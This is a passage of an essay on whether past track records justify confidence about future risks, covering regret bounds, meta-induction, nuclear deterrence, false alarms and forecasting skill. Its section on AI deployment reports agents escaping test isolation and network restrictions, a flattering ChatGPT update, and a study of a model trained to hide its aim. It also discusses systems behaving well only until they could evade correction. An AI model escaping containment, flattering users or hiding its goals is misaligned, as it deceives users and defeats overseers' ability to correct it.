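A method can also have low regret and still fail to detect that the mechanism has changed. Suppose an angler can fish from either bank of a river and can see how other people do on both. For the first 500 days all the fish are on the east side. Then the river shifts, and for the next 500 days they are all on the west side. An empty day counts as a loss of 1. If she uses the weighting method, she can expect about 10 empty days in the first half, while she is learning to prefer the east bank, and about 491 in the second half, because the west bank needs nearly 500 good days to offset its bad record. Her regret is still only about half a day, since anyone who stayed on one bank throughout had 500 empty days.

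She can do much better by also considering plans that change banks. There are 2,000 plans with at most one change, of which two stay on the same bank throughout and 1,998 cross on a particular day. If she treats each plan as a strategy and weights all 2,000, the bound on her regret is 62 days. The ideal plan has no empty days, so she can expect at most 62 in total. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1998 that a learner can get nearly the same guarantee without keeping track of every plan. After each round, the learner moves a small share of the weight back to strategies that have been doing badly, so that none falls too far behind to recover.

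The protection weakens as changes become more frequent, because there are more plans to compare. With ten strategies and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 34 if the best strategy never changes, 76 if it may change once, 198 if ten times and 521 if 100 times. Tossing a coin to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions would give 500 wrong answers on average, so a bound of 521 is of no practical use.

Each time the mechanism changes, someone using this method loses for a while before adapting. An angler can tolerate a bad fortnight, and learning by trial works well in much of ordinary life because the losses there are similarly tolerable.

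### From regret to an answer to Hume

Hans Reichenbach proposed a justification of this kind in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), before any of these bounds existed. He accepted Hume's argument, so he looked for something weaker than a reason to think induction will succeed. He compared us to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that if anything will, an operation will.

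Reichenbach thought induction aims to find the frequency that a series of events settles down to in the long run. If the frequency settles, someone who always estimates it by the frequency observed so far will eventually get as close to it as they like. If it never settles, no method will find a long-run frequency. So we may as well use induction.

But many other methods also reach the right frequency eventually. Someone could always add 100/n to the frequency observed after n cases. This shifts the estimate by a half after 200 cases but by only a thousandth after 100,000, so the method passes Reichenbach's test despite being absurd for any series of ordinary length. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, asks why we should trust science now if it will only start to outperform fortune-telling in a million years.

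Regret bounds go some way towards meeting this objection, because they apply after a finite number of rounds. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, uses such results to answer Hume. He first justifies meta-induction, which bases predictions on how well different methods of prediction have done. The version he favours predicts a weighted average of what the available methods predict, giving more weight to those that have outperformed it. We can prove by mathematics alone that its success rate approaches that of the best available method, even in a world where clairvoyants can see the future. We then observe that ordinary induction, which predicts events directly from past events, has done much better than its rivals. He argues that meta-induction therefore justifies favouring ordinary induction, and that this reasoning is not circular because the case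 for meta-induction never relied on the past resembling the future.

Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, concluded that the argument comes "remarkably close" to achieving this. His reservations mostly concern the move from meta-induction to ordinary induction. If ordinary induction stopped working tomorrow and another method began to do better, a meta-inductivist would gradually switch to that method. The mathematics therefore supports ordinary induction only for the next prediction, and only if its record is so much better than the others' that the weighted average nearly matches ordinary induction's own prediction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, also criticises this part of the argument. Schurz (2024) replies with a meta-inductive method that he says can justify generalisations as well as the next prediction.

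Regret bounds support a policy, applied over many rounds, of following the strategy with the best record and switching when the records change. People who defend a strategy by its record usually want to justify using that particular strategy on one new problem, and regret bounds do not justify that, even if the strategy has the best record at the moment.

Critics also ask which methods the learner is comparing. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* lists an expanding pool of strategies among the serious challenges to the claim that meta-induction is optimal. The learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in the pool, but that strategy may be poor if nobody has thought of a good one yet. One response is to make the pool enormous. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes a proposal by Ray Solomonoff in which every environment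 that a computer could simulate supplies an expert, so that some expert will do well whatever happens. But infinitely many experts cannot all have equal weight, because the weights must add up to a finite total. Solomonoff gave more weight to simpler experts, which is a form of Occam's razor, so his proposal starts from a principle that does not rest on performance.

Pitts raises a different problem, which is that people disagree about what has succeeded in the past. Billions of people believe that prophecy or divine guidance has sometimes succeeded where ordinary induction would have failed, and the ancient Stoics defended divination partly by its results. Dismissing these reports because miracles don't happen assumes that nature is uniform, which a person trying to justify induction is not yet entitled to assume. People who accept the reports could use meta-induction to support trusting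 induction most of the time and prophets occasionally. Schurz has proposed rules for deciding which testimony to accept, but Pitts doubts that they remove the need for judgement. The problem is mild for many practical records, such as the number of flights the Shuttle completed, which nobody disputes. It is more serious where people disagree about whether a strategy succeeded at all.

### Proxies and traps

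Regret bounds apply to a long series of trials with visible results. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that with existential risk, we can observe only proxies for the results and can't try again after a failure. We can work out how each difference affects the guarantee.

The learner adjusts its weights in response to the losses it observes. Suppose it observes a proxy that differs from the true loss by up to 0.1 in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, the proxy might understate the learner's total loss by 100 and overstate the best strategy's by 100, so the limit on the learner's true regret rises from 34 to 234. More rounds will not fix this, because the original limit shrinks per round as the series gets longer, but the proxy can still add up to 0.2 per round. To know that the proxy is never off by more than 0.1, someone must have compared it with the true outcome or have a theory of how the two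 are connected.

A learner can also satisfy the regret guarantee while causing an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose its choice in round 10 makes every strategy lose 1 in each of the remaining 990 rounds. The learner's total loss is at most 1,000. Regret compares strategies in the rounds that actually occurred, so the best single strategy has also lost at least 990. The learner's regret is therefore at most 10, well within the bound of 34, even if a different choice in round 10 would have avoided nearly all of the loss.

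The bounds above also assume that the learner finds out after each round how every strategy would have done. The angler could watch people on the other bank, but nobody can watch another humanity try a different policy. A learner who sees only the results of the strategy it used can learn about the others only by trying them, and trying all ten will kill it if any one of them is fatal.

Reichenbach defended induction by comparing it to fishing in an unexplored part of the sea, where a man who wants fish should cast his net even though he can't tell whether there are any. Henderson reports Marc Lange's reply that this advice presumes nothing is lost by trying. If the net might bring up a mine, the man would want to know something about the sea before casting it.

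### Reliable without knowing it

Some philosophers, called reliabilists, reject the regress at its first step. They hold that a belief is justified if a reliable method produced it, whether or not the believer has reason to think the method reliable. Reliabilism is a form of externalism, which allows justification to depend on facts the believer cannot check. For a reliabilist, someone may be justified in relying on a record of success because the mechanism behind it is still operating, even if they have never thought about mechanisms.

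In 1984, James van Cleve used externalism to defend the argument that induction will work because it has worked. The argument is itself inductive, but its only premise is that past inductions succeeded. Van Cleve argued that if induction is in fact reliable, a person who justifiably believes this premise can justifiably believe the conclusion without first knowing that induction is reliable.

A bad rule can support itself in the same way. Someone who always expects the opposite of what has happened so far will find that most of his predictions have failed, and by his own rule he should infer that the next ones will succeed. Henderson quotes David Papineau's reply that the argument for induction is "not supposed to do very much". It lets people who already trust induction check that their beliefs fit together, and is not meant to persuade anyone else.

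Reliabilism is harder to apply when a method is reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. Suppose a captain has steered by compass for twenty years and has always reached port. His ship carried wool last month, but this month it carries iron, which pulls the compass needle several degrees off. He doesn't know what is in the hold, and he reads the compass in the same way and with the same confidence on both voyages. If justification depends on reliability in the conditions of use, he was justified in trusting the compass last month but isn't now.

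That may be a legitimate use of the word "justified", but it can't help the captain decide whether to trust the compass, because the two voyages seem the same to him. Arguing from his twenty years of safe arrivals won't help either, because they support the same conclusion whichever cargo he is carrying.

A reliabilist also has to say which method the captain is using, because "steering by compass" has been reliable over his whole career, but "steering by compass with iron in the hold" is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The same problem arises with the mayfly, since heading for horizontally polarised light has succeeded for millions of years but fails beside an asphalt road. The narrower description gives the right answer in both cases, but only someone who already knows that iron or asphalt makes a difference would think to choose it.

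Reliabilism does explain why the cook who copies her mother's way of preparing cassava may be justified without knowing about cyanide, because the method works on the roots she is using, whatever she believes about it. The captain still doesn't know whether the compass works on this voyage, and more years of safe arrivals would not settle that. He would do better to ask what is in the hold, or to check his heading against the stars.

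## Four track records cited in debates about existential risk

No strategy has a track record against existential risks themselves, so people who argue about these risks cite other records. Four of these are humanity's long survival, the decades without a nuclear war, the many warnings about technology that did not come true, and the AI companies' release of one system after another without a catastrophe. For each record, we can ask what produced it and whether those causes are still present.

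### Surviving nature

*Homo sapiens* has survived every asteroid impact, volcanic eruption, ice age and plague of the past 200,000 years, so natural causes seem unlikely to drive us extinct in the next hundred. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this track record to estimate how high the risk could be.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" assumes a constant yearly risk of extinction, μ, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). Its baseline is a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, which would have made humanity almost certain to last 200,000 years. It then calculates the risk that would have made our survival only a millionth as likely. Setting e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.000001 gives μ = 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year, and the paper concludes that the true risk is almost certainly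 lower. A risk that would have made our survival a tenth as likely is 2.3/200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year, and the paper concludes that the true risk is probably below that too. The limits are lower if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that makes survival a tenth as likely | Yearly risk that makes survival a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
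| Early human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Over a century, even a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year adds up to only about 0.7%. The "probably" in the weaker limit is slightly imprecise, because how probable a risk is also depends on what we believed before looking at the record. Someone who initially thought 1 in 87,000 and the baseline equally likely would favour the baseline by ten to one after seeing the record.

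The calculation assumes that nature is no more dangerous to us than it was to our ancestors. This is very plausible for asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, since nothing people have done makes them more frequent. We are also harder to wipe out than our ancestors were, because there are far more of us. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach people in a wide range of environments and overcome their ability to learn about the threat and respond.

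Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found further support for the bound in fossil and geological evidence about extinction. Even the highest rate they found for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, is well within it. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once in six million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material come close to the bound, at about one every 17,000 years by a recent estimate. But communities in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, so most eruptions of this kind probably don't threaten the whole species. The anthropic shadow also makes little difference, loosening the bound by less than a factor of two in the simplest model the researchers tried.

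The assumption is weaker for dangers that modern life can amplify. A disease that would once have killed everyone in a few villages can now travel by air, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound is still useful in such cases because we can ask what could have raised the risk above it. If someone claims that natural diseases have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year, they are also claiming that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times worse, or at least 870 times worse on the strictest limit in the table.

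The bound also covers only extinction, but an existential risk may be a worldwide collapse with no recovery. For nearly all of those 200,000 years, people had no cities, farms or writing to lose, so their survival is little evidence about whether an industrial civilisation would recover from the same shocks.

The long record of human survival doesn't help estimate the risk from dangers that humans create, such as nuclear war, because those dangers didn't exist for most of it. Counting those years as evidence of safety would be like including a driver's childhood when working out how rarely she crashes. People make the same mistake when they argue that estimates of the danger from AI should start from zero because the base rate of human extinction is zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were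 between one in three and even. On those odds, if one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risks. They exclude human-made dangers from that limit and think these are probably the greater threat.

### Seventy-seven years of deterrence

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has been mutual since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the American monopoly. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since, and many people conclude from this that deterrence works and that we can keep relying on it.

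Seventy-seven years is a small sample. If every year carries the same risk, the 95% upper bound on that risk is 3.8% a year, which would compound to a 98% chance of nuclear war within a century.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | over 99.9% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |

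The last two rows describe very different futures, but the record favours the safer one by only two to one. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that history can't separate a risk of 1% a year from one of 2%, but can still set upper and lower limits on the risk. A risk of 1% a day is plainly too high, because it would make war almost certain within a year. At a risk of one in a million a year, deterrence could be expected to last about a million years, which the article considers far too optimistic given the near misses.

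Years without nuclear war cannot by themselves set that lower limit, because we would expect them even if the risk were zero. Martin Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war, and argues that we can learn more by studying how each coin behaved before it landed. By that test, 1962 was an alarming year. If Kennedy's odds were right, that one crisis implies an average risk of 0.43% to 0.65% a year over the whole period, assuming every other year was safe. A century with the same average would have a 35% to 48% chance of nuclear war. Nobody can check his odds, and he may have been wrong by a wide margin. But anyone who defends a figure of 0.01% a year has to explain why a crisis that looked so dangerous to the people managing it carried almost no risk of nuclear war.

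Near misses also raise doubts about what has been keeping the peace. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the system was faulty. It is unclear how close the world came to war that night, but deterrence did not help. Deterrence gives a government a reason not to strike first, and the danger was that Soviet leaders would think they were striking second. If Petrov's judgement prevented a war, the credit belongs to his scepticism rather than to deterrence, and we would want to know whether whoever has his job now is equally sceptical.

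Other things may have kept the peace in other years, such as memories of the Second World War or the lack of anything worth fighting over. The great powers of Europe did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914 either, and they had no nuclear weapons. Early in 1914, someone could have cited 43 years of peace as an argument for alliances and large armies.

An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2022) objects to the comparison with coins. It argues that a purely accidental war might fit that model, but that people can make choices that lower the risk, and that so much may change over a long enough period that compounding a fixed yearly figure means little. This seems right, and it is the best argument for defenders of deterrence. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so their leaders could communicate quickly in an emergency. If the two governments have kept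 finding and fixing faults, as engineers did with the Shuttle's main engines, an average over the whole period overstates how dangerous deterrence is now.

But other changes may have raised the risk. In 1949 there were two nuclear powers, so only one pair could fight a nuclear war. Today there are nine, which makes 36 pairs. Many of those pairs are friendly, but India and Pakistan have fought over Kashmir since both acquired the bomb. The first nuclear bombers took hours to reach their targets, whereas missiles take half an hour or less, so leaders have much less time to discover that an alarm is false. North Korea became the ninth nuclear power with its first test in 2006. If the number of powers matters, perhaps only the 20 years since then should count, and they don't rule out a risk of up to 14% a year.

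The 77 years without nuclear war are therefore good evidence that deterrence was not extremely dangerous throughout, since a risk of 10% a year would almost certainly have led to war by now. But they give little reason to think deterrence is safe enough to rely on for another century. To judge that, we would need to know how today's governments and warning systems behave in a crisis, which we can't learn by counting more quiet years.

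### Warnings that came to nothing

People who doubt a warning about AI often reply that earlier warnings, such as those about overpopulation, global cooling or coffee, were wrong. Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, says that he hears this argument constantly and can't see why anyone finds it convincing. He argues that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen. To conclude more, we would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers, and they have ignored plenty, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. He suspects that nobody has counted both kinds of mistake and that doing so may be impossible.

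Alexander found the same fault in an argument he had liked. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about AI, tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had taken this story as a useful warning against calling superhuman AI impossible, but he recognized that one expert's mistake about atoms is no better as evidence than one false alarm about coffee.

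Researchers have tried something close to the count Alexander had in mind. Dialogue Earth reported that they examined 88 cases people had labelled as unfounded health scares or environmental myths, and found only four false alarms. About a third of the cases showed evidence of a real risk, and another third were still unresolved. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner discuss such cases in response to the common claim that precaution leads governments to regulate many dangers that don't exist.

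The count of four false alarms is probably too low. When it first appeared, Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt but objected that it used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. If every open case turned out to be a false alarm, the total would be about 33 of the 88, still fewer than half, even though people had already dismissed all of these cases as false alarms. The count therefore does not support the claim that warnings are usually wrong. However, it covers regulated hazards such as chemicals, so it does not show how often warnings about the end of the world are wrong.

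Any such count also has to account for warnings that people acted on. Programmers warned that computers which stored only the last two digits of the year would fail in January 2000, and companies spent years correcting the software. Little went wrong, and many people remember the warning as a false alarm. It is hard to say how much would have failed without the repairs, but counting such cases as mistakes would make warnings look less reliable the more often people heeded them.

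Another form of the argument concerns repeated warnings. In *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), Alexander imagines a patient who takes 100 mg of an experimental drug against the advice of his doctor, who says nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient is fine. The doctor warns him not to go higher, but he takes 250 mg and then 500 mg, with no ill effects. He decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that the prediction "this will happen eventually, and it might happen now" has not failed when it doesn't happen now. He sees the same mistake in people who dismiss worries about AI because systems trained with 10^23 calculations, and then 10^24, proved safe.

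Some Astral Codex Ten readers replied that this assumes the point in dispute, because people agree that a large enough dose of almost anything is fatal but disagree about whether AI will eventually be dangerous. One asked how many safe doses there should be before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless. Others answered that the doctor should become slightly less confident of the danger after each safe dose.

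Suppose the patient raises the dose in ten steps. One doctor thinks there is a 90% chance that some step will kill him, while another thinks the chance is 10%. Both think that if there is a fatal step, it is equally likely to be any of the ten.

| Safe steps so far | Worried doctor: some step is fatal | Worried doctor: the next step is fatal | Relaxed doctor: some step is fatal | Relaxed doctor: the next step is fatal |
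|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The patient is right that his good results should make the worried doctor less sure that the drug is dangerous. After nine safe steps, that doctor's confidence should have fallen by almost half. But Alexander is also right, because the same doctor should now think the next step is five times as dangerous as the first. The relaxed doctor can stay relaxed throughout. Nine safe steps are nearly five times as likely under his starting estimate as under the worried doctor's, so they support his view, but not strongly enough to outweigh good initial reasons for worry.

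The result also depends on where the danger lies. If both doctors thought that only the tenth step could be fatal, nine safe steps would be no evidence. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only when it can overpower people is in roughly this position. They have to give reasons for expecting the danger at that point, since otherwise they could keep moving it to the next step. Someone who had named a particular amount of computing power as fatal would have been wrong. In the discussion under Alexander's essay, one reader asked for an example of a failed prediction about AI danger, and a critic of the essay admitted having no idea where to find one.

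It also matters why people give the warnings. Another reader argued that the Russian government gains by threatening nuclear escalation over each new weapon the West offers Ukraine, because the threats delay deliveries. The reader concluded that its past empty threats are good evidence that the next one is empty too. The doctor, by contrast, gains nothing from his warnings and gives them because nobody has tested the drug. For the same reason, past scares over coffee or video games are relevant to AI only if the present warnings have a similar cause, such as a dislike of novelty.

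Reassurances can also depend on causes that may change. Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry* describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear a nuclear chain reaction. French physicists had bombarded a large mass of uranium under water, and the reaction had died out because the neutrons it released moved too fast to split many more atoms. The physicists warned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general. In December 1942, a team in Chicago used graphite to slow the neutrons and kept a chain reaction going.

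This story is more useful than the one about Rutherford because it shows how the reassurance failed. The experiment was sound, but people could change the conditions and had strong reasons to. Sandberg suggests that we should extend such evidence to a new case only if nobody can change the conditions, the result changes smoothly with them, or the danger requires the thing shown to be impossible. He applies this to the claim that AI is safe because it is too unreliable to do much harm. Its unreliability may be a feature only of present systems, as the fast neutrons were a feature of the French experiment. And even if AI systems always make mistakes, people make mistakes too and can still be dangerous.

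The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the EA Forum) complicates both sides of this argument by observing that the community that studies existential risk tends to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks we should expect this even if those risks are no greater than others. Someone who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If researchers can then study it closely, there is about a 90% chance that they will become less worried, but otherwise the estimate stays at 10%.

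Suppose there are 20 such threats, all equally worrying at first, and researchers can study only ten thoroughly enough to settle how dangerous they are. They will probably stop worrying about nine of those ten but remain worried about all of the other ten. Garfinkel puts climate change among the threats that are easier to study, because researchers have climate models with some proven accuracy and evidence of how past temperature changes affected living things. He wrote that researchers studying AI that escapes human control have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may be very unlike future ones.

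So AI may be prominent among existential risks only because people understand it so poorly. Garfinkel accepts this but denies that it makes the worry irrational. Someone may believe that understanding the risk better would probably reassure them, yet be unable to rule out that it would terrify them. Until they understand it better, they have more reason to work on AI than on a danger they have already investigated and found to be small.

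His point also weakens the argument from false alarms. We can call an alarm false only after somebody has settled it, so the known false alarms come mostly from the group that is easier to study. Even if nine in ten settled alarms were false, and the same rate applied to the others, each unsettled alarm would still have a one in ten chance of being right, which is an enormous risk when the warning is about extinction. A sceptic needs a reason to think the chance is far lower for AI, and a worried person needs a reason to start as high as 10%. Garfinkel says he starts with a low probability and needs arguments to raise it, while some others seem to start near 50% and wait for evidence to lower it. Past alarms can't settle which starting point is right, just as nine safe doses couldn't settle the disagreement between the two doctors.

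### Releasing AI one system at a time

AI companies have a track record of releasing many systems and correcting many faults. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that the best way to deal with the problems of releasing AI is to learn quickly from experience and make careful adjustments. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it said it had once expected AI to suddenly become able to transform the world, but now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, so that people could make each one safe by learning from the one before.

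In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, because it feared misuse. It released smaller versions first, found no strong evidence of misuse, and published the full version nine months later. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the program had started to flatter them and praise bad ideas. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, but the company withdrew the update within days and promised to check for flattery before future releases. Nobody had to foresee this fault, because it became obvious in use and was easy to reverse.

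The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a broader reason for confidence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations and laws take time to adapt. They argue that companies and governments will want to see a system perform reliably where less is at stake before they let it make important decisions. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. On this view, each release is a small step, with time to correct mistakes before the next.

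Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this process will break down when it matters most. They divide the development of AI into the time before any system could overpower humanity and the time after. Engineers can test their methods, fail and try again before that point, but afterwards the methods have to work the first time, on a kind of system nobody has been able to test them on. They compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't repair once it has left.

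The cause of good behaviour may change between weaker and stronger systems, so a long record with the weaker kind may not show how often to expect failures from the stronger kind. It would if the two differed only in how much harm a failure would do. But a system that could not get away with harming people has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, because its makers would notice the harm and retrain it. That reason disappears once a system could get away with it. We would therefore see good behaviour from the weaker system whether its aims were good or bad, just as the farmer would have fed the chicken whether he was fond of it or fattening it for slaughter.

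Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that description. They think a system's power depends largely on the access people give it, so they doubt that any system will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. They regard the risk that a system deceives its testers as an engineering problem to work on during development and after release. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in effect that a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain access that nobody gave it. Both sides can agree that earlier releases went well and still disagree about whether the decisive one will be similar. The company that sold its drug in 98 towns faced the same question about the hospital ward.

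In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposedly isolated during a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that people found the breach, published detailed reports and paused some training while they strengthened their safeguards. Critics can point out that the isolation failed, and that OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got around network restrictions during training. The company stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models.

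Two such incidents in three months suggest that OpenAI's first repairs were incomplete, but the company survived both and could try again. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with the first failure that nobody survives, and surviving other failures can't show how that one would go. The record of iterative deployment is good evidence that it can handle faults like flattery, which appear in weak systems and do limited harm, but much weaker evidence that it can handle faults that a system might have reason to hide until it was strong enough.

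Researchers can study that second kind of fault by creating it on purpose, as the rescue team could by asking volunteers to climb. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, trained a model to pursue an aim that it would not reveal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary user does, and failed. The model was far too weak to resist inspection, so the three successes may not be repeated with a model that could. The fourth team's failure is more worrying for anyone who relies on experience with released systems, because most of that experience comes from ordinary users.

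## Whether forecasting skill carries over to existential risk

The patient's safe doses could not show which doctor had started from the right estimate. An obvious next step is to ask someone who has proven good at estimating. Researchers have measured the success of such people more carefully than most track records are measured, so in forecasting the argument from past success starts from better evidence than usual.

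### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, ran a tournament in which competing teams put probabilities on hundreds of questions. Most were about political events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. They recruited thousands of volunteers online, and each year they grouped the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams for the following year.

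The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't) for each possible answer and adds up the squares. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* converts scores into equivalent levels of confidence and accuracy. A forecaster who is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which was roughly the middle of the field. The best superforecaster in the second year scored 0.14, close to the score of someone who is always 93% confident and is right 93% of the time.

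About 70% of superforecasters kept that status the next year, whereas only about 2% would have done so by luck alone. Some of them may have kept it because they worked in the new teams, which were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. But across all the forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, so most of the best forecasters were not just lucky.

There is also some evidence about what produced the skill. The best forecasters were more intelligent and open-minded than the rest, knew more about politics, and spent more time updating their forecasts. The project also gave randomly chosen volunteers an hour of training in probability, which improved accuracy in all four years. That training should help with almost any question, but knowing about politics helps less with a question about AI, and frequent updating helps only if relevant news keeps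 arriving.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) also points out that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. IARPA chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, while many estimates of extinction risk are below 1%. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a forecaster says 1 in 100. Her tenfold error adds only 0.00016 to her Brier score on average, while the gap between the middle of the field and the best superforecaster was 0.18. She could therefore have an excellent score, even on questions about rare events, without being able to tell 1% from 0.1%.

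### Lewis's case for a best guess

Lewis used a record of this kind in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023). The paper addresses the worry that an action's distant effects probably outweigh its immediate ones, although we know almost nothing about them. For example, a donation that saves children from malaria might raise or lower the population, and a larger population might be good or bad for later centuries. Some philosophers respond by using a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which often leaves them unable to say which of two actions is better. Lewis prefers to give a single best guess and admit that further thought could easily change it. Nobody can check guesses about distant effects, so he looked at how accurate best guesses are in the most similar field where people can check them.

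In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the other 27 countries and did no research, but he answered 10%. None did, and he scored 0.02 (lower is better), almost the same as the median forecaster. Over all his questions he averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone who insisted on a wide range of probabilities might have been unable to say whether an even-money bet against a referendum was worth taking, and so missed a good bet.

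Lewis expected critics to reply that political questions come with base rates, and he admits that his 10% came mostly from one. He answers that base rates soon stop being enough. In early 2019, someone forecasting whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as Donald Trump's chief of staff could look up how long White House staff usually stay. But if the press then reported that Mulvaney's job was at risk, the forecaster had to decide, without a base rate, whether to raise a 10% chance of his leaving to 11% or 67%. People who make such judgments still do better than chance, and their accuracy tends to improve as they update. Lewis concludes that questions about distant consequences may be harder, but are not different in kind.

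The Mulvaney example supports him less than it seems to. A forecaster who follows politics has read about many officials who were said to be in trouble, and has seen how many of them kept their jobs. That experience gives the forecaster an informal base rate, and in December the forecaster will learn whether they used it well. Forecasts of how an increase in population will affect the next thousand years have no similar base rate, because nobody has observed such an effect even once.

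### Familiar surprises and unfamiliar ones

DiGiovanni replied to Lewis in his 2025 work on unawareness, crediting Clifton with the main points. He accepts that how long the war in Ukraine lasts, for example, depends on more details than anyone can list, but he argues that those details are variations on social forces that forecasters know fairly well. He contrasts this with asking whether a campaign for AI regulation would raise or lower the chance that a superintelligent system permanently imposes bad values. The answer could depend on mechanisms nobody has thought of, any of which might turn a helpful campaign into a harmful one.

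Lewis could answer that politics is full of surprises too, and that forecasters' scores already reflect any failure to expect them. That is true, but the scores cover only surprises of the size that a year of politics tends to bring. A forecaster who has handled those well has had no practice with the arrival of machines more capable than people.

DiGiovanni also argues that forecasters' success is evidence that intuition can be fairly precise in familiar fields, which he finds impressive, but doesn't show how precise it is elsewhere. In a comment on *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, he calls the extrapolation to advanced AI "very underdetermined". He adds that superforecasters who have debated AI risk at length still give estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude. If their intuitions were accurate, we would expect more agreement.

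*Probabilities prioritization and bayesian mindset*, by the pseudonymous Violet Hour, compares trusting a forecasting record to believing that rain will keep making pavements wet. We believe this about rain partly because it has always happened, and partly because we know that rain is wet and wets what it falls on. To trust forecasters on distant events in the same way, we would need to know roughly what makes good forecasters accurate and why that should work for those events. Violet Hour thinks we know enough to do this for wars in the next year or so, and would happily defer to forecasters' combined estimates, because whatever drove earlier leaders to war is likely to recur and some forecasters have shown that they can track it. For events further off or of a new kind, Violet Hour thinks nobody has explained forecasting skill well enough to show its limits, so expecting it to extend that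 far is only "a hope".

Violet Hour also suggests that, in the meantime, people who forecast advanced AI compare their pictures of how it might develop rather than their probabilities. Violet Hour thinks these forecasters are often like someone who sits down to play poker without knowing the rules, and who should ask about the rules before estimating anyone's chance of a flush.

### Asking superforecasters about extinction

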